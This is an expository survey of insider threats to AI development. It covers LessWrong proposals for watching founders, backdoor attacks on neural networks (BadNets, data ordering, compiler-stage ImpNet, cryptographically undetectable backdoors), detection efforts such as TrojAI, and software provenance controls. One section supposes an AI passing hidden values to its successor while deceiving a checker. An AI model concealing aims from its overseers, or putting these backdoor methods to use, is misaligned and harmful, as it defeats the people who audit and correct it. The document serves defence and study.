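*The Need for Human Friendliness*, a later post on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagines that Yudkowsky's institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, builds a provably Friendly AI before anyone can build a dangerous one. In this scenario, Yudkowsky rules everything a year and a half later, with his senior colleagues as his ministers. The poster used him only as the most obvious example and meant the argument to apply to anyone building such a system.

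The post puts the chance of this kind of outcome, given such a success, at about 15%. It multiplies four numbers to get 0.2: 1 because nobody knows what goes on in another person's head, 0.5 because many or most people are selfish, 0.8 because looking altruistic attracts more support than announcing a plan to take over the world, and 0.5 because people can act well enough to hide their motives, as spies do.

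The arithmetic deserves little weight, and the poster admits in a footnote that the numbers were probably chosen largely to justify the 15%. The figure for selfishness assumes that a founder is as likely to be selfish as a random member of the public, but someone who spends years at an obscure nonprofit may be less selfish than average, or more ambitious. Ordinary selfishness is also very different from wanting to rule the world. If one person in twenty is selfish in that stronger sense, the same calculation gives 0.02. The poster calls the four points "reasonably independent", but people who want that much power may also be unusually good at hiding it, which would raise the figure again.

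The post's better argument does not depend on numbers. People on LessWrong had already argued that a benevolent AI and a hostile one might behave alike while gaining power, because both would need it. The post applies this to founders. One who wants to help everybody and one who wants to rule them would both raise money, recruit talented people and talk about altruism, so years of good conduct are little evidence of which kind a project has. A black-box audit has the same weakness when a model behaves well until its trigger appears.

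The poster did not think the problem was urgent, reasoning that a selfish founder and an altruistic one would have to solve nearly the same technical problem to avoid disaster, and that a world ruled by Yudkowsky would probably be better than the present one. But a project may wait too long, because subversion can begin with the first design, as Myers had warned. A team that keeps no records in its early years also cannot produce them later.

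### Watching the builders

*The Need for Human Friendliness* suggests three remedies. The most drastic is to record the main researchers with cameras and microphones and have a hundred volunteers review all the recordings each day. If ten researchers were awake for sixteen hours, each volunteer would have a manageable hour and a half or so to review, but with a thousand researchers that would rise to 160 hours per day. The volunteers would also need enough skill to recognise a backdoor as somebody typed it.

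The volunteers would need checking too. One commenter joked that people would later know them as the hundred Grand Moffs, after the provincial governors in *Star Wars*. Another replied that such a large conspiracy would probably leak, and that nobody could bribe all the volunteers if the project readily accepted more. This is a fair argument for having many volunteers, provided the founder does not choose who joins. A third commenter worried that so much openness would attract a government, which might see the project as a weapon.

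The second remedy, lie detection, was not good enough at the time, though the poster thought it might improve before anyone needed it. But someone who has pretended to hold certain goals for decades might be able to answer as if those goals were real without showing signs of lying. A commenter thought that after so long the pretended goals might well become the real ones. The poster answered that a careful deceiver could prepare for this by telling herself, at each success or hardship, that it served the original aim.

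The third remedy is an organisation large enough for its members to check one another's work. The poster admitted not knowing what such an organisation would look like. Yudkowsky had earlier explained why it might help: people are not very trustworthy but want others to be, a person's excuses are less likely to fool an outsider than the person making them, and a group shares fewer selfish goals than any one member has. This reasoning assumes that the members differ, so a founder who hires loyal friends, or pays everyone in shares of the same prize, gets much less protection from having a large group.

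### Why inspection at the end is not enough

The post rejects the seemingly simplest safeguard, reading all the team's code once it has finished. Talented programmers could hide what they liked in the code, or change a few key lines after the inspection and launch before anyone looked again. For example, they could replace the "CEV of humans in world" with the "CEV of humans in room". CEV stands for *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The altered AI would apply the same procedure only to the people who built it.

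Comparing hashes would expose a last-minute change only if someone outside the team controlled the launch, and it would not reveal a flaw the inspectors had missed.

A mathematical proof would not show that the builders can be trusted either. When a commenter objected that the scenario gave too little weight to "provably friendly", the poster answered that a proof could show that the AI pursues its specified values correctly without showing whose values they are. Wheeler's test has a similar limit, since it doesn't show whether a compiler's source code is free of malicious code. Another commenter asked how much anyone would bet on being able to follow the proof for the AI that was actually built, and the answer was "Very little."

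In the most far-sighted reply, a commenter pointed out that the AI would have learned much of its goal content, perhaps most of it, and stored it in its own internal form rather than in the code. Inspectors would need a tool to translate that form, and would have to trust whoever told them that the tool worked. They would also have to trust the AI to answer questions honestly. The commenter did not think the case completely hopeless, because an honest team would want to understand its own AI's goals and would build tools to do so. Outside inspectors could use the same tools, if the team trusted them not to steal its ideas for a rival project.

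Modern AI developed much as this commenter expected, and white-box auditors rely on software to interpret a model's weights. The reassurance about the team's own tools is weaker because it assumes that the team shows outsiders the same version it uses. This assumption matters because an altered tool can hide a backdoor, as Thompson's disassembler did.

### Several teams that check each other

Another commenter proposed that several teams each build their own AI. Every team would check all the others' designs, and none would switch on its AI until all the teams agreed. The AIs would then compare goals, and all would shut down if any conflicted.

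The commenter saw several problems with this. If one team was much more competent than the rest, the others might accept its design. Splitting that team up would reduce the danger but make success less likely. Honest teams might always produce slightly different goals, so the AIs would shut down every time. The longer the process took, the greater the risk that an outsider would switch on something dangerous, or that one of the teams would do so by accident.

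Like diverse double-compiling, the proposal uses work of separate origin as a check, but it lacks an exact comparison like the one in Wheeler's final step. Two honest AI teams would almost certainly produce different systems, so a difference between them would be weak evidence of subversion. Agreement would be weak evidence against it, because an AI with a hidden aim could misreport its goals. The proposal's checking by people could still work, as long as the teams are of similar skill and do not all depend on the same tools.

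### What distrust costs a secret project

*Snowdenizing UFAI* (unfriendly AI), a LessWrong post written after Edward Snowden leaked US intelligence files in 2013, treats suspicion as a way to slow down a dangerous project, whereas the proposals above all treat it as a way to make a project safer. The post proposes that researchers pledge to fight unsafe AI development through internal channels, through outside allies or by telling the public. Even without a leak, managers would no longer be sure of their own staff. The post reports that after Snowden's leak, intelligence agencies slowed their own work by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opened sensitive files, and probably also by tightening their vetting and turning away otherwise suitable candidates.

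Several commenters thought the pledge would backfire. Agencies would avoid hiring anyone who had signed it, leaving their AI projects with fewer people who cared about safety. A public leak might lead a government to speed up its project and hide it better. A country that trusted its staff more could overtake one that trusted them less. Leakers would also be a problem for the careful projects that the post was meant to protect.

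One commenter doubted that managers had much to fear. About five million Americans held high-level security clearances, and the commenter could think of perhaps ten or twenty leaks on ethical grounds in two decades. Twenty leakers would be one for every 250,000 holders. But this counts only people who went public, and another commenter wondered how many had secretly given information to an enemy. Nobody outside the agencies knew that number.

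Well-meaning projects also have to decide how much speed to give up to have a second person check the work. The new rules were also a response to theft, and a second person who watches someone open a file may not notice a planted change.

### Malice by design

By 2016 researchers had published hundreds of papers on AI safety, most of them about accidents and bad design choices. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, wrote about what they called "intentional malice in design". They list groups that might build a harmful AI on purpose, including armies, governments, companies seeking monopoly, doomsday cults and criminals. They also include AI safety researchers, who might create a dangerous system to justify their funding. They don't estimate how likely any of these is in the list, but including safety researchers matters for the verification problem because they are also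 the people others would call in to inspect.

Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a malicious project would benefit most from secrecy and a lack of oversight. They favoured an expert board to review research proposals, and described how a hostile group could prevent one from being set up by spreading doubt about the danger, as campaigners have done over climate change, or by bribing a small country to stay out of a treaty. Even a well-run board would judge only what a group proposed to build, so an insider could submit a harmless proposal and then build something else.

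They also argued for open source code, noting that intelligence agencies had tampered with closed software and hardware, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge. They conceded that publishing an AI's code might help criminals turn a safe system into a harmful one, and did not know how to prevent this. Open code also helps less with a trained model than with an ordinary program, for the reason the LessWrong commenter gave.

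### Could an AI pass a backdoor to its successor?

In all these scenarios the suspects are people. LessWrong users later suggested that an AI helping to build its successor could, like Thompson's compiler, insert a hidden change into each new version.

| | Compiler | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What people can review | Source code | Training data and the model's design |
| What they actually run | The compiled binary | The trained model |
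| How one version shapes the next | It compiles the next compiler | It helps to prepare the next model's training |
| Where a hidden change survives | In the binary | In the weights |

Suppose a checking program asks a model which futures it values, and the model answers that it likes those with a lot of suffering. The checker marks this as very bad and asks for a correction in the next version. The model could prepare training that changes its successor's values, or training that makes the successor keep the old values, give the right answer whenever the checker asks, and pass the same concealment on to later versions. The checker would then get satisfactory answers either way. On the most pessimistic view, once such a model has revealed a bad aim, nobody could ever fully trust a correction, even after verifying every input and testing the result hard.

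Some people who replied questioned whether a model would do this. One suggested that an AI would know about such attacks and rebuild itself from scratch to avoid them. Another argued that developers would replace any model that spent computing power on something other than its task. Neither argument is very reassuring, because a model trying to keep its aims would have no reason to rebuild itself, and the concealment might use too little computing power for anyone to notice.

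A more practical reply was to build the AI from small, well-defined parts with no spare capacity, and to stop the higher-level parts from changing the lower ones. This would limit the effects of a bad plan. The approach would be difficult to apply to a large language model, where a single network performs most of the functions and nobody can tell which weights are spare.

The analogy also doesn't fully support the pessimistic view. Thompson's backdoor persisted because the subverted compiler translated the clean source code. A new AI model usually starts from random weights, so its predecessor can affect it only by supplying something used in its development, such as training examples, code or grades. If the developers got all of these elsewhere, the old model would have no obvious way to pass anything on. A compiler can also insert exactly the same instructions every time, whereas an AI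 model has to recreate the hidden behaviour in its successor through training, which may weaken or distort it.

The analogy gets stronger as models do more of this work, and Claude already does some of it at Anthropic. A developer could apply Wheeler's idea by having an unrelated model do the same jobs for a second training run. But the two runs would not produce identical files, so the developer could compare only the behaviour of the two trained models, which could look the same until a trigger appeared.

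## Backdoors in trained networks and the proof that some cannot be found, 2017 to 2024

In 2017, three researchers at New York University planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories, and measured how well the backdoors worked. In 2022, a group of cryptographers proved that examining a finished model cannot reveal certain backdoors, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

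### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the design and tests the result on pictures the trainer has not seen. The trainer cannot add a separate component to detect a trigger, because the customer would notice the extra parts, so the network's weights must both recognise the trigger and do the ordinary job.

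In the simplest experiment, the researchers copied some of the training pictures of handwritten digits, lit up a pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right-hand corner, and labelled each copy as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. That corner is always dark in normal pictures, so no normal digit would set off the backdoor. The trained network misread more than 99% of the marked digits as intended. Its error rate on normal digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the marked copies, so a customer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one.

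The next experiment used American traffic signs, with a yellow square sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

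Many developers download a trained network and retrain its last layers for a new task, so Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives this. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. It classified 74.9% of normal Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than a network without the backdoor, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker, so retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it. The researchers could also strengthen the backdoor before retraining by amplifying the inputs to the neurons that responded to the sticker. When they multiplied these inputs by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% without it.

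They found those neurons by comparing the network's activity on pictures with and without the trigger. An auditor who did not know the trigger could not make that comparison.

### Clean data and clean code are not enough

Checking the stored training data can miss a backdoor like those in BadNets. An insider could leave every stored picture untouched and add a few lines to the training program that alter some pictures in memory just before the network is trained on them.

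If the owner checks the program's learning steps too, the insider can still plant a backdoor by changing the order of the data. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and the effect of a batch depends on what the network has already learned. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that uses only genuine examples with correct labels. To imitate a poisoned example, the attacker looks for a batch of genuine ones that together push the weights in nearly the same direction as the poisoned one would. Training programs normally shuffle their data at random, so an insider would only have to replace the shuffling. Reordering can also sabotage a network, and in one case it cut accuracy by about 61 percentage points.

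An architectural backdoor is built into the way a network's layers are connected. An insider could add a path that responds to a particular pattern in the input and overrides the rest of the network. Retraining on clean data, even from scratch, changes the weights but leaves the connections between layers unchanged.

Developers often compile a trained network into machine instructions so that it runs faster. *ImpNet* (2022), the attack most similar to Thompson's, inserts a backdoor at that stage. The data, training code and weights can be clean, and the hash of the weights will match the approved one. The researchers examined an infected language model with Ghidra, a tool for reading compiled programs. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 but had not changed the top-level map of the program's steps. They judged that finding such a backdoor in the compiled model is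 intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

*ImpNet* also collects results from earlier attacks on image classifiers. They come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Where the attacker acts | What an auditor could check and find clean | Average success when the trigger is present | Accuracy lost on normal inputs |
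|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (BadNets) | Training code, wiring | 92.7% | 2.4 points |
| Order of the data | Every training example | 45.1% | None |
| Wiring | Training data, weights | 89.1% | 1.5 points |
| Finished weights, edited by hand | Training data, training code | 98.8% | 1.2 points |
| Compiler | Training data, training code, weights | 100% | None |

Reordering was the least reliable attack, with success rates from 16% to 91%. The other attacks usually worked, and an owner who checked only the data and the training script would have missed several of them.

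### What "undetectable" means

Researchers had proposed many ways to detect backdoors, but attackers kept finding ways around them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether some backdoors could evade every possible test.

In their example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Snoogle keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model gives whatever answer Snoogle wants. It can then sell this service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

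The definition compares two ways of producing a model. The honest procedure takes training data and returns a model, h. The dishonest one returns a model, h′, together with a key. Both involve random choices, so each could produce many different models. A test, A, examines a model and outputs 1 if it looks suspicious and 0 if it does not. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the gap

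|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time of the test grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the gap eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this kind. In practice the tester might as well toss a coin.

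Measuring accuracy is also an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy. As with audits, undetectability is *black-box* if A has access only to the model's answers and *white-box* if A also has access to its weights.

### A backdoor made from a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor that uses a checksum, a calculation on the digits of the input. Suppose an application is a string of six bits, in three pairs, and the secret is 1, 0, 1. The backdoor opens if the first pair contains an odd number of ones, the second an even number and the third an odd number. The application 11 01 10 does not open it, but changing one bit in each of the first two pairs gives 01 11 10, which does. With three pairs, about one application in eight would open the backdoor by accident. With 2,048 groups of bits, the chance falls to 1 in 2²⁰⁴⁸,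 but an attacker still needs to change at most one bit in each group, plus one bit that sets the answer.

This would fool someone who tests the model on random applications. But an inspector could read the secret in the model, and anyone who collected enough doctored applications could work it out.

A *digital signature* solves the second problem. The signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check them. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

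Snoogle can divide each loan application into three parts: w, the details that matter; y, one bit for the answer the attacker wants; and s, the unimportant digits. If f is the honest model, the backdoored model is

- g(w, y, s) = the answer that y asks for, if s is a valid signature of (w, y);
- g(w, y, s) = f(w, y, s), otherwise.

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with its private key, and writes the signature into the unimportant digits. In an ordinary application those digits are not a valid signature, so the model gives its normal output.

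The proof relies on the functions f and g giving the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature. If a tester can tell them apart by querying them, at least one query must have contained a valid signature. The tester does not have the private key, so that signature must be forged. Telling the models apart is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible. The proof assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, and the construction works for any model.

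A full copy of g does not help anyone find a trigger, because it contains only the public key. But it would help an inspector notice the backdoor, since a loan model has no obvious reason to check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a signature checker from four layers of a neural network, which might look more natural, but they could not prove that an inspector would miss it.

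They also considered a customer who trains the model a little more, hoping to damage any backdoor. Training measures how a small change to each weight would affect the answers, then adjusts the weights accordingly. A dishonest trainer can defeat this by putting three identical copies of the network side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. The measured effect of every weight is therefore zero, and training leaves the network exactly as it was. An inspector could notice the three copies, so this trick too works best against a customer who does not look inside.

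### A backdoor that survives full inspection

In the white-box result, the tester has the weights, the design and the training data. It applies to a method called *random Fourier features*, which uses a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the weights of this layer at random and never adjusts them. Training only decides how much each hidden unit should count towards the final answer. If x is the input, gᵢ the random weights of unit i and bᵢ a random shift, the unit outputs

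cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ·x means multiplying each number in x by the matching weight and adding up the results. Adding a whole number to gᵢ·x leaves the output unchanged, while adding a half reverses its sign.

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list of numbers, k, as the key. He then draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To use the backdoor, he adds k to the input:

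cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + 2π(gᵢ·k)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ·k is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the unit's output changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign in the same way, so their weighted total does too, and the model's answer flips from "refuse" to "approve". This fails only if the total was already almost zero. The key can also be mostly zeros, so the attacker has to alter only a small part of the input.

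The doctored weights lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Someone who knows the direction of k can see the layers immediately, but from any other direction the weights look like an ordinary random cloud.

The proof shows that any successful test for the backdoor could also be used to recognise the pancakes. A researcher could take weights of unknown origin, use them as a hidden layer, train the rest of the network and apply the test, which would reveal whether the weights were doctored. Earlier work had shown that recognising the pancakes is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points. Some of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, so an efficient test for this backdoor would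 be a breakthrough in code-breaking.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative. The construction relies on a different conjecture, that nobody can efficiently find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

In both constructions, the dishonest trainer uses the customer's data and follows the prescribed training method exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. Inspection does not reveal these backdoors, but anyone who sees an application before and after it is doctored can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. Examples do not give away the signature backdoor, though inspection might. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could withstand both.

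### How far the theorem reaches

The black-box theorem covers every model, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box theorem requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. That theorem's proof works by disguising one random distribution as another. In a language model, training has adjusted the weights in every layer, and nobody has a formula for how they would be distributed without a backdoor.

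The backdoor is also less useful than it appears. Most image classifiers have *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, and attackers can often find these without any key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based construction, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor would still be undetectable, but the key would give its owner little advantage over outsiders.

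Their own construction avoids this problem and extends to deep networks. The first layer must have fixed random weights that compress the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The key lets the trainer change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, which could help a forbidden input pass as a familiar one. Without the key, finding even one pair of substantially different inputs with almost the same output is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The dishonest trainer knows where one such pair is, but honest networks of this type contain them too, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the two kinds of network apart.

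Other researchers have brought the idea closer to the models that people use. Some have planted backdoors in language models with *obfuscation*, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it, though this method is far too slow to be practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern image classifiers, including transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It also describes an earlier backdoor for language models that nobody can efficiently trigger without the secret, even with full access to the weights, although an inspector might still notice that something is there.

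Defenders have better prospects against insiders who can only add training examples. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a network trained on poisoned examples has to learn the rule that separates triggers from normal inputs. If the training procedure can learn this rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret behind the rule was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When learning the secret would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

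This defender needs inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor who only suspects a backdoor does not have. The result also assumes that the attacker influences training only through the labels, so it does not cover an insider who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. A company should therefore guard its random number generator, which few people would consider a security risk, and its stored weights at least as carefully as its data.

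### If the owner supplies the randomness

The undetectability theorem concerns a tester who receives only the finished model. If the model's owner specifies the data, the training program and the random numbers, and can confirm that the trainer used them, neither of the white-box constructions works. The signature backdoor also fails, because the prescribed program would not have put a signature checker in the network.

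Revealing the random numbers after training doesn't prove that the trainer drew them properly, because doctored ones look just as random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the owner supply the numbers or that the trainer prove they were drawn properly. Several computers could also generate them together. Each computer commits to a number before seeing the others', and the training program uses the sum, which is random if even one computer picks its number at random. A company could give the computers to different teams, so that an insider would have to corrupt all of them to rig the sum.

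The owner then has to check that the trainer followed the instructions. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computer ran a given program, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than running the program. The owner can also repeat the training and compare the results, but a large model's training is hard to repeat exactly.

A more basic limitation is that the owner must know what the right data and program are. Goldwasser and colleagues admit that their suggestions suit a customer who is renting computing power, and that a customer who also needs the trainer's expertise is much harder to protect. An AI company is like the second customer, because it relies on its own engineers to choose the data and write the program. If one of them has poisoned the data, repeating the training exactly will produce the same backdoor. Wheeler's test has the same limit when a compiler's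 source code is malicious.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor before trying to remove it. The mathematician Or Zamir, one of the four who proved the undetectability theorem, compared this to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if their hands were already clean.

The 2022 paper offered one way to neutralize a backdoor. The owner runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This masks small, precise changes an attacker has made to the input. It works only if the noise is larger than those changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

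Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a better method for some tasks, based on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose that a calculator adds numbers from 0 to 99 and drops any hundreds, but gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

1. 27 + 60 = 87.
2. 45 − 60 = −15, which becomes 85 when the calculator adds 100.
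3. 87 + 85 = 172, which becomes 72 when it drops the hundred.

All three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error soon becomes tiny, even though the user never finds out which sums the calculator gets wrong.

This simple version would not stop a clever saboteur, who could spoil 27 + 45 by corrupting every sum whose answer is 72. Those are only 1% of all sums, but the third question would always be one of them.

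The 2024 paper therefore uses a different method for models whose correct answers follow a nearly straight-line rule. To check the answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, so an accurate model will nearly always answer correctly there. If the model gives 14 at distance 2 from the suspicious input and 16 at distance 3, the rule implies 10 at distance 0. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results. The defender never relies on the model's answers at or near the suspicious input, which the attacker may have corrupted.

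The paper proves similar results for polynomial rules and for a class that includes shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a few yes-or-no questions. The defender can easily check every assumption except that the correct answers follow such a rule. The results hold however the attacker built the model, provided it is accurate on average, which the defender can test with a small random sample. They could apply to a simple credit-scoring model, but nobody knows a comparable rule for what a language model should write.

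The straight-line method also magnifies small errors, in its basic form by a factor of roughly the number of values in the input. An attacker can still shift an answer within that margin.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also wait until somebody tries to use the backdoor. The undetectability theorem concerns a tester who has a model but no reason to suspect any particular input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked what changes if the defender sees the trigger and has to decide whether to block it.

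They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all except a small fraction, ε, of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

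With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on how flexible the models are. Flexibility is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of error is roughly d × ε, up to a constant factor, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of error is about 0.1%.

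The defender wins by training new models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers. The samples are unlikely to include the altered inputs, so the new models learn the general pattern without the exception. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about the input being checked, the defender rejects that input.

This may take far too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for types of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions exist and that obfuscation is possible. The attacker can scramble both the clean and the backdoored model so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even while looking at the trigger. A neural network can imitate any such program, so some networks have no efficient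 defence. The theorem does not address whether ordinary training would ever produce such a network.

Decision trees show that defending against a backdoor can take much less computation than learning. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long chain of questions to single them out. If inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches the end of any particular chain of 30 questions. The defender counts the questions each input goes through and rejects inputs that need too many. This means checking how the model reached its answer rather than the answer itself, and researchers would like to do the same with neural networks.

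Step 2, which picks the trigger at random, is the weak point for protection against insiders. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. A real insider chooses the trigger and can design the model around it from the start. Their safety guarantees therefore don't apply to such an attacker, although their impossibility result does.

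### TrojAI and detection in practice

While theorists studied the limits of inspection, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid researchers to develop ways of detecting backdoors. It announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and extended it in 2022 to include removing backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. These included image and text classifiers, agents trained by trial and error, and eventually large language models. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside and cannot see how they were trained.

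*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. One of them, *weight analysis*, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models, when the inspectors had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

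*Trigger inversion* works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, for example, a detector could search for the smallest sticker that makes the network read every sign as a speed-limit sign. If a tiny yellow square is enough, the network probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it needs a lot of computing power. The theorem also shows that it must fail on some backdoors. A signature backdoor has no single sticker to find because each input needs its own signature, and finding the key to the pancake backdoor would require solving a lattice problem.

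The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural" trojans. Trigger inversion is therefore useful for finding ordinary faults, but a trigger does not prove that an insider planted a backdoor. Methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another, and teams had to work hard to adapt them.

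Nobody found a reliable way to remove a backdoor without harming the model. The programme's methods could weaken a backdoor, but defenders could not be sure it was completely gone. This is consistent with the 2024 proofs, which apply only where the correct answers follow a simple rule.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They conclude that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". TrojAI had less time to study large language models because it started working on them only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

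The programme's results may also overstate how well the detectors work. The teams could not see the test models, but the people who planted the backdoors were not trying to evade one particular detector. An insider with access to the company's own detector could keep adjusting a backdoor until the detector missed it.

Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including careful sourcing of data, checks on a model's provenance, filters on its inputs and monitoring while it runs. A company that trains its own models can check provenance more easily than most of the organisations TrojAI was designed for, because it can keep records of the whole training process, although these records help only if the insider cannot rewrite them.

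## Two-person review and signed builds in the software industry, 2020 to 2025

Large software companies had already built provenance records for ordinary programs, and AI companies inherited many of their controls. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, explains one such system in detail. Borg runs programs across Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization is a check that a program must pass before Borg will start it. The check is meant to prevent any employee from reaching users' data alone. It also has to stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, because the system cannot distinguish the two.

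In 2021, Google proposed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification based on this system, which it had by then used for more than eight years. SLSA defines graded levels of protection, so a customer can ask a supplier for, say, Build Level 3. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025). Levels for the build environment and for dependencies, the outside code that a program includes, were still in development.

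### From a programmer's machine to a running service

Suppose a programmer at a hospital software company wants to change the code that controls who can open a patient's file. She writes the change on her own machine, where she can write any code she wants, and submits it to the repository, where the company keeps its shared source code.

At Google, an engineer other than the author must approve most changes, and the owners of the affected system must agree. At its highest source level, SLSA requires two trusted people to agree to each change. This multi-party authorisation stops an insider who acts alone and writes something obviously malicious. The SLSA specification lists a real case that a second reader could have caught, in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap added code that redirected funds to the contractor.

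An insider can also try to get round the rule. The specification describes several ways to do this, with a remedy for each:

| What the insider does | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Gets harmless code approved, then changes it before it enters the repository | Any change cancels the approval |
| Approves her own work from a second account, or through a bot she controls | Track who controls each account, and don't count bots as reviewers |
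| Names a malicious program `help.md`, because documentation files need no review | Remove such exemptions |
| Submits one change that adds malicious code and another that removes it, so that the reviewer sees no difference overall | Review every step, or merge the steps into one |
| Uses administrator rights to switch the rule off, adds her code and switches it on again | Require a second person for administrators' actions too, and log them |

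None of this helps if both people are corrupt. SLSA's only advice on collusion is to add more reviewers or more senior ones, and it warns of diminishing returns. It does not address reviewers who approve without reading, or who read carefully but miss a well-disguised flaw. In all these cases, the record contains the same two names and an approval. An insider who can choose her reviewer needs only one careless colleague, so the rule protects better if the company assigns reviewers.

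After a reviewer approves the change, a build system compiles it. Google runs its builds in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request them, and isolates each build from the others. The programmer therefore cannot get her change approved and then compile something different on her own machine. Isolation also prevents her from using one build to replace a tool that the next build relies on.

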